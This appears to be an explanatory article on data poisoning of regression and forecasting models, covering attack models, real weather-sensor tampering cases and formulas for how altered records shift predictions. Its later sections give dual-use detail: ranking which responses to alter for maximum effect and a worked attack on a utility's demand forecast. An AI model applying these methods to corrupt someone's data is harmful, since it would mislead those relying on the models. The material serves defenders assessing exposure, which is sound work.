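# Data poisoning of regression and forecasting models: how altered records shift predictions

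## Regression, forecasting and the corruption of their records

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. A regression model learns from past cases to predict a number, such as a drug dose, a house price or tomorrow's electricity demand. Someone who can add cases or change existing ones can shift the predictions without modifying the model directly.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, write that regression is used to set medication doses, control physical machinery and manage power supply. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, add that it is used to monitor aircraft engines and manage hedge funds. They also note that the training data often come from suppliers whom the user only partly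 trusts, or from networked sensors that are easy to compromise.

Most research on poisoning concerns classification, in which a model predicts a category, such as spam or not spam. Regression gives an adversary more options, because a number can be wrong by any amount and in either direction, while a category can only be swapped for another category.

### Fitting a line to records

A regression starts from a table in which each row is a record, with one or more predictors (the quantities known in advance, written x) and a response (the number to predict, written y). The example used throughout this section comes from *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), which took 101 yearly records, from 1900 to 2000, of how long Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stayed frozen. The predictor is the year and the response is the number of frozen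 days. A straight line fitted to the records slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, or one day per decade.

A linear model multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds a constant, the intercept. The residual of a record is its response minus the model's prediction for it. Square the residuals, average them, and the result is the mean squared error (MSE). Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard method, picks the coefficients that make this average as small as possible on the records at hand. Write the predictors as a matrix X, with one row per record and a column of 1s for the intercept, and the responses as a column y. The coefficients are then

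β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

For three records with x = 0, 1 and 2 and y = 1, 2 and 6, the formula gives an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 2.5. The predictions are 0.5, 3 and 5.5, the residuals are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and the MSE is 0.5.

That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because least squares chose the line to fit those three records. Analysts therefore fit the model to one set of records, the training data, and measure its error on another, the test data. Poisoning researchers normally keep the test data clean. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, for instance, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) measure damage as the difference in test MSE between the clean model, fitted to the true records, and the poisoned model, fitted by the same method after the adversary's changes. An organisation that draws its test data from the same source as its training data may be testing on altered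 records too, so its test MSE can be low even when its predictions are badly off.

Two common variants of OLS penalise large coefficients to reduce overfitting to the training data. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero. LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so removes those predictors from the model.

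Forecasting can use the same machinery. An autoregression, as the textbook section *Autoregressive models* defines it, is a regression of a variable on its own past values:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the value at time t, c is a constant, the φs are coefficients and eₜ is random noise. With c = 2 and a single coefficient φ₁ = 0.8, if today's value is 10, the forecast for tomorrow is 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. The training table now consists of overlapping stretches of one series. Each value, except those near the ends, appears p + 1 times, once as a response and p times as a predictor, so one false value contaminates several rows.

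### Why a distant record pulls so hard

OLS squares the errors, which makes it sensitive to records far from the rest. A lecturer's blog post, *least squares as springs* (2020), describes a physical model in which each record is a fixed peg, the line is a rigid rod, and a spring that can pull only vertically joins each peg to the rod. A spring's force is proportional to its stretch, and its stored energy is proportional to the square of the stretch. The rod settles where the total energy is lowest, which is the least squares line.

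A record ten times as far from the line pulls on it ten times as hard. A record near the end of the line also turns it more easily than one near the middle, an effect statisticians call leverage. The post demonstrates this with data on life expectancy and income per head in more than 30 Asian countries. Moving only the leftmost point noticeably rotated the whole line.

The arithmetic is simplest for a flat line, where least squares gives the average response. Suppose nine records have a response of 0 and a tenth has a response of 10. A line at 0 fits nine records perfectly, but the sum of its squared errors is 100. A line at 1 misses every record, but its sum is 9 × 1 + 81 = 90, so least squares selects it. If the tenth response is 1,000, the line moves to 100, and the method sets no limit on how far one record can move it.

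### Accidents and adversaries

An outlier of this sort may have an innocent cause, such as a misplaced decimal point or a broken sensor, whereas somebody chooses a poisoned record for its effect on the predictions.

This matters most when there are many bad records. Suppose that ten out of 100 records each carry an error of 20 units, and that the model is again the plain average. If the errors are accidents, as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and the average typically moves by about 0.6. An adversary would make all ten positive, which would move the average by 2. If the table grows to 1,000 records with 100 bad ones, the accidental shift shrinks to about 0.2, but the deliberate shift is still 2. Collecting more data therefore reduces the effect of random errors, but not the effect of an adversary who controls a fixed share of the records.

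Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, also distinguish random disturbances from poisoning when they discuss LASSO. LASSO selects few predictors, which makes it less sensitive to random disturbances in the data. But poisoning introduces a systematic bias, and LASSO's selectivity may make that bias easier to exploit.

A poisoned record doesn't have to look strange, either. Mei and Zhu imagined an adversary who wants to hide the warming of Lake Mendota by making the fitted slope zero, and who can change only the recorded number of frozen days. They worked out the smallest change that would flatten the line under two measures of size. If size is the total number of days changed, the adversary should alter only the last of the 101 records. With the slope rounded to −0.1, their formula gives a change of about 172 extra days of ice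 in a single winter, which anyone glancing at a plot would question. If size is the sum of the squared changes, the adversary should tilt the whole series by taking up to five days off the early winters and adding up to five to the late ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that real adversaries will often prefer small changes to many records. Sensors tend to come from a few manufacturers and share flaws, so someone who can compromise one device can compromise many more with little extra effort. Each subtly altered record does less damage, so the adversary needs more of them, but a defender who spots crude poison may discard the entire training set, which would defeat the attack.

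Researchers disagree about what makes a poisoned record look normal. Jagielski and colleagues generated some of their poisoned records from a distribution with the same means and covariances as the true data, and described them as close to genuine. But they then pushed the values to the ends of the permitted range, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that a filter for extreme values can catch such records.

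### Altered history and altered inputs

An adversary can also falsify the inputs to a finished model instead of its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning, which happens at the training stage, from evasion attacks, which change the input to a deployed model in order to change its output.

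When a model sets drug doses, falsifying one patient's recorded weight at the clinic changes only that patient's dose. If someone instead falsifies the training records from which the model learned how weight relates to dose, every later patient's dose can change until someone refits the model to clean data.

In forecasting, the same false record can corrupt both a model's input and its training data. Suppose that an adversary reports today's value in the autoregression above as 15 when it is really 10. Tomorrow's forecast rises from 10 to 14, although the coefficients have not changed. If the operator later refits the model to the updated series, the false value can alter the coefficients too.

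### From robust statistics to security

Statisticians studied bad data long before security researchers did. In robust statistics, they asked how large a share of the data can be wrong before an estimate becomes worthless (the breakdown point), and they developed methods that limit the damage. Huber's method gives large residuals less weight than squaring does. RANSAC repeatedly fits the model to random subsets and discards records that fit badly. Jagielski and colleagues argue that these methods handle noise well but that an adversary can construct records to get past them.

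According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, when security researchers fed fake network traffic to a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008 another group poisoned a spam filter by sending it spam padded with words from legitimate email, which made the filter block more legitimate email. Both systems sorted inputs into categories, as did the systems studied in most poisoning research for years afterward.

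Poisoning research first studied regression methods as classifiers. Xiao and colleagues attacked LASSO, ridge and the elastic net, which combines the penalties of the other two, in models trained to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones. Each model learned from 300 files, described by counts of 114 keywords. With under 5% of the records poisoned, the keywords that LASSO selected matched its original selection hardly better than chance. With 20% poisoned, its classification error rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge was somewhat more robust, perhaps because it spreads its weight over more keywords. Copying training files at random and flipping their labels did much less harm, so the damage depended on the choice of records as well as their number. It is less clear how much of this applies to numerical prediction. The fitting equations are the same, but the experiment measured how many files were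 misclassified, not how far predicted numbers moved.

Mei and Zhu's 2015 attack on OLS concerned a numerical response. They framed poisoning as a trade-off between the adversary's gain from the altered model and the effort of altering the data. Three years later Jagielski and colleagues presented the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, with data on health care, loans and house prices. They wrote that nobody had considered poisoning attacks in regression before, which overlooks Mei and Zhu's attack. Earlier attacks on classifiers had fixed the label of each poisoned record and adjusted only its predictors. Jagielski and colleagues adjusted the response as well, and in the worst case the MSE rose to more than 150 times that of the clean model. Regression still gets less attention than classification, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues complain that most existing studies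 assume an adversary who wants maximum damage and does not mind being caught.

Someone assessing a model needs to consider how far an adversary could move its predictions, how much effort that would take and whether anyone would notice. When the line fitted to the Lake Mendota series is extended to 2050, tilting the series by adding amounts that lie on a straight line raises the forecast by about 10 days of ice. Altering only the last winter raises it by about 12. The poisoning rate, the share of training records that the adversary has altered, is about 99% for the tilt and 1% for the single false winter, yet the tilt is far harder to see. The false winter ends up some 165 days further from the fitted line than the true one would have been. The tilt leaves every residual unchanged because the refitted line absorbs the added amounts completely.

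Vassilev and colleagues write that indiscriminate poisoning, which raises a model's overall prediction error, usually shows up in its standard performance metrics. Here, the training MSE would not change. Somebody could catch the tilt only by comparing the series with an untouched copy, or by waiting for enough new winters to show that the forecast was wrong.

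## Stating what the adversary can change, knows and wants

Tilting the Lake Mendota series requires write access to nearly every record in it. Someone who can only report this year's ice can add at most one false winter. Researchers therefore start from an attack model (also known as a threat model), which lists what the adversary can do to the data, within what limits, what they know and what they want. Any damage the researchers measure applies only under that attack model.

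### Access to the records

Jagielski and colleagues study an adversary who adds records without changing existing ones. They give the example of VirusTotal, an online platform that gathers signs of malicious software from the public, including the people who write such software. They argue that these attacks are getting easier because many organisations now regularly refit their models to new data.

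If the adversary adds p records to n true ones, the poisoning rate is ε = p/(n + p). Adding 25 records to 100 true ones gives a poisoning rate of 20%, but the ratio of false records to true ones is 25%. Anyone comparing papers has to check which of these two figures each paper reports.

The damage depends on whether the adversary can add, overwrite or delete records, even when the number of records affected is the same. Take 100 records whose responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model that predicts their average, 0.5. An adversary who adds 20 records with a response of 1 raises the prediction to 0.58. Overwriting the 20 lowest responses with 1s raises it to 0.68, because this removes low values as well as adding high ones. Deleting the 20 lowest records raises it to 0.6, and inspecting the remaining records one by one would reveal nothing false, because they are all genuine.

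An adversary may also be able to change only certain columns of the table. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish adversaries who can change only the responses, only the predictors, or both. Mei and Zhu's attack on the Lake Mendota series changed only the responses. Someone who tampers with a thermometer corrupts a predictor in any model that uses temperature to predict something else. Someone who fabricates a patient's entire record controls both the predictors and the response. The distinction disappears in an autoregression, because the same values serve as both predictors and responses.

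### Limits on the changes

Every attack model must limit the adversary, because an adversary with no limits could move an OLS prediction anywhere, as the earlier flat-line example showed. Jagielski and colleagues cap the number of records the adversary can add, and let it choose any values within the range of the training data. One extreme value in the true data can make that range much wider, so if a table of ordinary houses includes one mansion, every poisoned record can have the mansion's price.

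Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write out two kinds of budget. In the bounded one, the adversary may alter at most k records, moving each predictor by no more than δ and each response by no more than ν:

|x̃ − x| ≤ δ and |ỹ − y| ≤ ν

Here x̃ and ỹ are the altered values. Setting δ to zero gives a response-only attack, and setting ν to zero gives a predictor-only attack. In the other budget, the adversary replaces up to k records with arbitrary ones from a fixed domain, such as the set of physically possible values.

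A limit on total change, by contrast, lets the adversary concentrate the change in one record or spread it over many. Mei and Zhu got two answers for Lake Mendota, one implausible winter and a slight tilt across many winters, because they added up the changes in two ways. A limit on the adversary's effort is the hardest to write down because effort depends on how the records are produced. Falsifying two records may take no more effort than falsifying one.

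### What the adversary knows

Jagielski and colleagues define a white-box adversary as one who knows the training data, the fitting method and the fitted coefficients. The adversary in Sosnin and colleagues' work also knows the initial parameters, the order in which training reads the records, and the state of the model at every step. Hardly anyone outside the organisation would know all this, but Sosnin and colleagues want to calculate the worst damage possible under a given budget. Knowing less never helps an adversary, so a guarantee against the best-informed one also holds against any other with the same budget. They have achieved exact guarantees only for small models.

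The black-box adversary of Jagielski and colleagues knows which predictors the model uses and how the organisation fits it, but doesn't have the training data. The adversary therefore collects a substitute data set, fits a copy of the model to it and designs the poison against the copy. Müller and colleagues also used substitute data. Their attack changes only responses and moves each one to either a lower or an upper limit.

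Querying the model can replace some of this knowledge. Jagielski and colleagues describe an attack that pushes values to the ends of the permitted range. They query the model at each set of predictors and assign the response at the opposite end of the range from its prediction. If the model predicts 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the poisoned record gets a response of 0. The adversary needs rough statistics of the data and the model's predictions, but hardly any knowledge of how the fitting works.

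Researchers use the labels "white-box" and "limited knowledge" inconsistently. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the training data, the model and its objective, but they call this limited knowledge because the adversary does not know which defence is in place. Under Jagielski and colleagues' definition, the same adversary would be white-box. A defence that survived a "white-box" attack may therefore have faced an adversary who did not know it was in place.

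### What the adversary wants

Security researchers also call indiscriminate poisoning an availability attack. A targeted, or integrity, attack changes chosen predictions and tries to leave the others unchanged. Test MSE, the usual metric, does not distinguish between the two. For 100 predictions, the MSE is 1 whether every prediction is wrong by 1 unit or 99 are perfect and one is wrong by 10 units.

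Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish error-generic attacks, which aim for large errors of any kind, from error-specific attacks, which aim for errors of a particular kind, such as overestimates. Their experiments, like most earlier ones, use error-generic attacks, and Jagielski and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. The distinction matters for regression because an adversary with money at stake will usually care about the direction of the errors. A borrower wants a lower estimate of risk and a seller wants a higher valuation, and neither gains from errors that fall on both sides. The published increases in MSE are therefore an imperfect guide to what such adversaries could achieve.

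Some adversaries may want only to change one coefficient, whatever happens to the predictions. Mei and Zhu's adversary wanted a slope of zero because the slope was the evidence of warming. This aim makes sense wherever people draw conclusions from the coefficient itself, as they do with a climate trend or the estimated effect of a drug.

### A few free records or many small changes

Poisoning studies have usually assumed that the adversary controls few records but has wide freedom in choosing their values. Jagielski and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider poisoning rates above 20%, because an adversary can realistically control only a small fraction of the participants in crowdsourcing or the packets in network traffic. Their second reason is that learning an accurate regression may be impossible at higher rates.

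Where sensors share a flaw, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reject the first reason and expect many small changes instead.

The two assumptions can describe attacks with identical effects. Suppose that 1,000 records have responses near 0.5 and the model predicts their average. Raising 20 of them to 1 moves the prediction by 0.01. So does raising all 1,000 by 0.01. The total change is 10 units either way, but the other measures of effort disagree:

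| | 20 records raised by 0.5 | 1,000 records raised by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 2% | 100% |
| Sum of changes | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of squared changes | 5 | 0.1 |
| Shift in the prediction | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The right-hand attack may be the easier of the two if all 1,000 readings come from one model of sensor with the same flaw. An assessor who rules out poisoning rates above 20% would still dismiss it as impossible.

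The second reason, that accurate learning fails at high poisoning rates, depends on how far the adversary can move each record. If half the records are 0.2 and half are 0.8, we cannot tell from the table which half is true. If every record is wrong by at most 0.01, so is the average, and the model remains useful, though biased. High poisoning rates therefore make sense only with a tight limit on each change, which is the combination Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have in mind.

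The share of records an adversary is assumed to be able to alter should depend on where the records come from. A low share is reasonable for a table built from thousands of unconnected contributors. If one supplier provides 40% of the table, however, that supplier could corrupt up to 40% of the records if it is dishonest or compromised. It therefore makes more sense to count independent sources than records when setting this share.

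### Tampering outside the laboratory

Some of these assumptions can be checked against court records. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, 2024) reports that Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 so that federal crop insurance would pay them for a lack of rain. The conspirators covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collected the water. Both men pleaded guilty, received short prison sentences and agreed to pay over $6.5 million in all.

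The insurance pays according to a rainfall index rather than how much grass the farmer grew. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage* (2024) describes the calculation, which divides the country into cells a quarter of a degree on each side, estimates the rain in each cell from at least four nearby stations, and compares the two-month total with the cell's average since 1948. Average rain gives an index of 100. A farmer with 80% coverage receives a payment when the index falls below 80.

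Suppose, to simplify the real interpolation, that four stations count equally and that each would have recorded the average of 4 inches. Covering one gauge with a pan lowers the estimate to 3 inches and the index to 75, so the policy pays. Stopping the gauge from reporting would have been less useful, because the calculation uses whichever stations report that day and another station could replace it. A covered gauge keeps reporting zeros, which count toward the estimate.

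The farmers falsified the input to a fixed formula, not a learned model. Their readings could also enter the long-run average, which is estimated from past data, but the effect there would be tiny. Under-reporting one year's rain by an inch lowers a 70-year average of 4 inches by about 0.014 inches. It would also work against the farmers, since a lower average makes later payments less likely. The basic design remains in use. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index* describes a change of data provider for some programs from the 2027 crop year, with scientists still interpolating from thousands of gauges and stations.

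The tampering left visible signs. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that technicians found cut wires on New Year's Day 2017, and that more than a dozen repair tickets from two states followed by the end of April. One gauge had a cake pan on top. The meteorologist who ran the regional office said the staff had not considered that people were doing this. By the end of June the conspirators had collected about $3 million. Under the rules in the Risk Management Agency's summary, the rainfall data are "conclusively presumed to be accurate", so a repair ticket alone would not stop a payment.

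A suspected case in Paris is similar. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes two evenings in April 2026 when the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped suddenly, the second time from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The betting site Polymarket used those readings to settle bets on the day's high. One trader staked $119 and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), and an analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Police were still investigating the cause that month. No learned model was involved here either, because the reading decided the bet directly. But temperature readings are also archived, so a spike made for a bet could enter the training data of a model the culprit didn't know about.

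Both the proven case and the suspected one involved a few instruments, large changes and little effort to hide them, which fits the older assumption better than the newer one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that crude attacks are common where the damage is done before anyone can intervene, and here the money was paid before anyone investigated. Poisoning, by contrast, has to go undetected until the next refit and beyond. Investigators also find cake pans more easily than they find a thermometer that reads half a degree too high, so the known cases are little guide to how often people attempt anything subtler.

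Documented cases of poisoning a regression model in actual use are much harder to find, though some lists of incidents suggest otherwise. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) presents four "prominent real-world" cases. One is the warfarin experiment, in which Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a dosing model in the laboratory, and Hershkovitz's own entry calls it a research demonstration. Another, on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, is also a demonstration by researchers. The other two concern a chatbot and a network of pro-Russian websites, neither of which is a regression model. Hershkovitz also states that criminals manipulate trading algorithms so that they misprice risk, but names no incident.

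The rain gauge case shows that people will falsify measurements, repeatedly and in person, for a few million dollars. If a model trained on the gauge readings had determined the payments, the same access would have let them poison it.

### An attack model for a demand forecast

A hypothetical utility forecasts each summer day's peak demand, in megawatts (MW), from the day's high temperature. It fits an OLS line to 300 days from the last three summers, using temperatures from one airport station and demand from its customers' meters. To forecast tomorrow's peak, it enters the national weather service's predicted high. Crosier (2026) notes in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* that an extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot day can add hundreds of megawatts to a city's demand. This example therefore assumes a slope of 200 MW per degree, with demand reaching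 10,000 MW on a hot day.

The adversary sells electricity at short notice and profits when the utility has arranged too little the day before. It therefore has the error-specific aim of making forecasts too low, above all on hot days. It cannot tamper with the model or the weather service's forecasts, but three kinds of access remain plausible.

| | Spikes at the station | Edited temperature archive | Under-reading meters |
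|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | Predictor, as the station records it | Predictor, in stored records | Response, as the meters record it |
| Records altered | 3 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Change per record | 9°F up | 1°F up | 0.6% down |
| Must know | That heat raises demand | The same, and a way into the database | A flaw in one make of meter |
| Main cost | Three visits to one station | One intrusion | One exploit, used on many meters |
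| Forecast error | About 18 MW too low on an average day | 200 MW too low every day | 60 MW too low on a 10,000 MW day |

The spikes are 9°F (5°C), as large as the one in Paris. Adding them on three days of average temperature raises the average recorded temperature by 0.09 degrees. A day at the true average temperature then looks 0.09 degrees cooler than average, so its forecast drops by about 18 MW, at roughly 200 MW per degree.

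With the edited archive, the model learns to associate 90°F with the demand that actually occurs at 89°F. The slope stays at 200 MW per degree, but the intercept falls by 200 MW, which lowers every forecast by the same amount. An adversary who could reach the thermometer but not the archive would have to make it read one degree too warm for three summers to get the same result. After one summer, the effect would be roughly a third as large.

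The figures for the meters are based on the assumptions that 30% of demand passes through the flawed make and that each of these meters under-reads by 2%. Recorded demand therefore falls by 0.6%, and every forecast falls by the same percentage because OLS coefficients scale with the responses.

The attacks differ just as much in how likely the utility is to notice them. On a plot, the three spikes would appear as very hot days with oddly ordinary demand. The archive edit leaves the residuals unchanged, but its effect shows once the model is in use. The weather service's temperatures are correct, so actual demand keeps coming in about 200 MW above the forecast, and a utility that tracks its errors could correct for that within weeks. If the meters continue to under-read, recorded demand will keep matching the forecasts. To find the missing 60 MW, the utility would have to compare its meter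 readings with the power it feeds into the network.

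## Calculating how far one altered record moves a prediction

The forecast errors in the utility example were easy to estimate because two of the three attacks changed every record by the same amount or percentage. The effect of changing a single record depends on where that record lies relative to the other records and to the point being predicted. For least squares, a spreadsheet can calculate this effect exactly with a few short formulas.

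### Changing one response

To predict the response for a new case, write its predictors as a column x₀, with a 1 at the top for the intercept. The prediction is x₀ᵀβ̂. Substituting the OLS formula for β̂ turns it into a weighted sum of the training responses:

prediction at x₀ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, where wᵢ = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the column of predictors for record i. If an adversary changes yᵢ by Δ, the prediction moves by wᵢΔ, whatever the other responses are.

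With a single predictor, the weight simplifies to

wᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/S

where x̄ is the average of the predictor and S is the sum of squared distances from that average. Take nine records, at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Then x̄ = 5 and S = 60, and the weights in the prediction at x = 9 are:

| Record at x = | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
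| Weight | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Raising the response at x = 9 by 10 raises the prediction at x = 9 by 3.78. The same increase at x = 1 lowers that prediction by 1.56, because lifting the left end of the line tips the right end down. For a prediction at x = 5, every weight is 1/9, so it makes no difference which record the adversary picks.

A record's leverage, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, is its weight in the prediction at its own position. In the example, leverage runs from 0.11 in the middle to 0.38 at the ends. The leverages in an OLS fit add up to the number of coefficients, so the average is the number of coefficients divided by the number of records. A model with 50 coefficients and 300 records has an average leverage of 1/6, compared with 1/150 for a straight line fitted to the same records. Adding predictors therefore lets a typical record move its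 own prediction further.

In a larger table of n records, the weight is roughly (1 + z₀zᵢ)/n, where z₀ and zᵢ are how many standard deviations the case being predicted and the altered record are above the average. The utility in the earlier example had 300 days of data. If someone under-reports demand by 1,000 MW on a day two standard deviations hotter than average, the forecast for another day that hot falls by 5/300 of 1,000 MW, or about 17 MW. The same change to the record of a day of average temperature lowers that forecast by about 3 MW.

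An adversary who can alter responses needs little information to make this calculation. The weights do not depend on the responses or the fitted coefficients, and the utility's predictor is the temperature at an airport, which anyone can look up.

### Adding a record

A new record changes XᵀX as well as y, so the formula needs one more step. Let r be the new record's residual measured from the clean line, and r′ the residual that remains after the refit. The OLS equations imply that the coefficients move by (XᵀX)⁻¹x_c r′, where x_c holds the new record's predictors and X still contains only the clean records. At the new record's own position the line therefore moves by hr′, where h = x_cᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_c. That movement is also the difference between r and r′, so r′ = r/(1 + h). The prediction at x₀ moves by

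x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_c · r/(1 + h)

If an attacker adds a tenth record at x = 5, 10 units above the line fitted to the original nine, its leverage relative to those nine is 1/9. Its residual after refitting, r′, is therefore 9, and every prediction rises by 1.0. If the added record is at x = 9 instead, still 10 units above the line, the prediction there rises by 2.74 and the prediction at x = 1 falls by 1.13.

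Moving the record further out increases the damage only up to a point. If d is the record's distance from the centre, the slope changes by rd/(66.7 + d²), which peaks when d is about 8.2, at x = 13.2. Beyond that point, the line can pass close to the record with only a slight tilt. The prediction at x = 9 rises most, by 3.0, when the record is at x = 11.7. A rule that keeps new records inside the range of the true ones would therefore reduce this effect by less than a tenth.

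A false record is harder to spot by its residual when its predictor value is far from the others. At x = 25, the record is 10 units above the clean line but only 1.3 units above the refitted one. Sorting the refitted model's residuals would probably not reveal it, although its predictor value would stand out in a plot.

These figures hold the residual fixed, but a real limit is more likely to apply to the response itself, as in the attack model of Jagielski and colleagues. Suppose that the nine true responses are 10, 20, ..., 90, all on the line y = 10x, and that a new response must lie between 10 and 90. A new record at x = 9 with a response of 90 is on the line and changes nothing. The adversary can raise the prediction at x = 9 most by adding a response of 90 at about x = 6, which raises it by 4.7. Adding a response of 10 at x = 9 lowers the same prediction by 21.9. The electricity seller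 in the utility example wants low forecasts on hot days, which is the easier direction when demand rises with temperature.

Changing a predictor value in a record is equivalent to deleting the record and adding it back with the new value. Deleting a record whose residual in the current fit is e moves the prediction by −we/(1 − h). Suppose the record at x = 5 in the table above is changed to x = 9 and its response stays at 50. Deleting the original record has no effect because it lies on the line. Adding it back at x = 9, 40 units below the line, lowers the prediction there by 11.3.

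### Which responses to alter

Suppose the adversary can change k responses, each by at most 10 units in either direction, and wants to raise one prediction as far as possible. Altering responses leaves XᵀX unchanged, so the effects of the separate changes add up. To do this, the adversary chooses the k records with the largest absolute weights, then raises the responses with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones.

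For the prediction at x = 9 and k = 2, this means raising the responses at x = 8 and x = 9, which moves the prediction by 6.89. With k = 5, the adversary would also raise the responses at x = 7 and x = 6 and lower the one at x = 1, for a total shift of 12.7. No other choice of k records moves the prediction further. If the permitted change differs from record to record, the adversary ranks records by the weight multiplied by the permitted change.

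A defender can do the same calculation before any attack. If responses can only lie between 10 and 90, one false response can move the prediction at x = 9 by at most 0.378 × 80, or about 30 units. Adding the next largest weight to 0.378 before multiplying gives a limit of about 55 units for two false responses.

The attack also changes predictions that the adversary may have wanted to leave alone. Raising the responses at 8 and 9 raises the prediction at x = 5 by 2.2 and lowers the one at x = 1 by 2.4. A straight line has only two coefficients, so moving one prediction always moves others. A model with many predictors gives the adversary more room to change one prediction while keeping others in place.

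Ranking stops being exact once the adversary adds records or changes predictors, because each change alters the leverage of the others. Adding one record at x = 9 with a residual of 10 raises the prediction there by 2.74, but adding two such records raises it by 4.30, less than twice as much. Ranking also fails for indiscriminate attacks, because each change's effect on the squared error depends on the other changes, so the adversary has to choose the records jointly.

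### One record is enough to break the fit

In the flat-line example, one record with no limit on its response could move the fit any distance. The same is true of any OLS prediction that gives the record a nonzero weight, because the prediction moves by wᵢΔ. The breakdown point of OLS, the smallest share of records that can move a prediction any distance, is therefore 1/n, which approaches zero as the number of records grows. By comparison, the median of nine responses stays within the range of the true ones until an attacker corrupts five of them.

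Penalties on the coefficients reduce the weights but do not prevent poisoning. In the nine-record example, a ridge penalty strong enough to halve the slope cuts the last record's weight in the prediction at its own position from 0.38 to 0.24. An adversary can offset this by multiplying the false response by about 1.5.

Limiting the responses prevents breakdown in the strict sense, but it does not keep the model useful if the predictors are unbounded. Adding a record at x = 1,000 with an unremarkable response of 50 to the nine records on the line y = 10x reduces the slope from 10 to less than 0.001, and the model then predicts about 50 for everything. The range check therefore has to cover the predictors as well as the response.

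### How damage grows with the poisoning rate

With many poisoned records of the same kind, the shift in a prediction and the rise in MSE grow at different speeds. Take 900 clean records, 100 at each position from 1 to 9, and add records at x = 9 that lie 10 units above the clean line:

| Records added | Poisoning rate | Shift in the prediction at x = 9 | Rise in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
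| 18 | 2.0% | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 90 | 9.1% | 2.54 | 1.89 |

Doubling the number of poisoned records from 9 to 18 nearly doubles the shift but nearly quadruples the rise in MSE. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that this pattern holds for a wide class of models when the poisoning rate ε is small. Their motivation was the training of language models, but the theorem covers any fit that minimises a smooth loss. If θ₀ stands for the clean parameters and θ_ε for the poisoned ones, then

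θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

excess error ≈ ½ε² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

H measures how sharply the clean training loss curves around its minimum, and G measures the curvature of the error on clean test data. The vector g is the difference between the loss gradients on poisoned and clean data, both taken at θ₀. For OLS, the first line reduces to the formula for an added record without its divisor. Omitting the divisor makes little difference while the total leverage of the poisoned records is small.

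For small shifts in the parameters, the excess error grows with the square of the shift, because the clean parameters minimize the error and its slope there is zero. A defender who watches only the MSE will therefore underestimate the harm from a low poisoning rate. Cutting the rate from 2% to 1% removes three quarters of the excess error, but a targeted adversary can still cause half of the original shift in a prediction.

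The theorem requires that the clean loss have a single well-defined minimum near θ₀, that θ₀ also minimise the test error, and that the poisoned records come from a fixed distribution. If θ₀ does not minimise the test error, as with a ridge penalty or early stopping, a term proportional to ε appears and dominates at small enough rates. This term can have either sign, so a little poison may reduce the test error. The theorem also does not cover an adversary who makes each poisoned record more extreme as their number falls, and the breakdown argument shows how much damage such an adversary can do.

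Halder and colleagues also prove an exception, which applies when the clean data are heavy-tailed (extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve) and the fitting method clips extreme values at a threshold. A high threshold preserves the information in rare but genuine extremes, but it also lets each poisoned record shift the fit more. The best threshold therefore depends on the poisoning rate ε, and as it changes with ε, the excess error grows as a fractional power of ε instead of its square.

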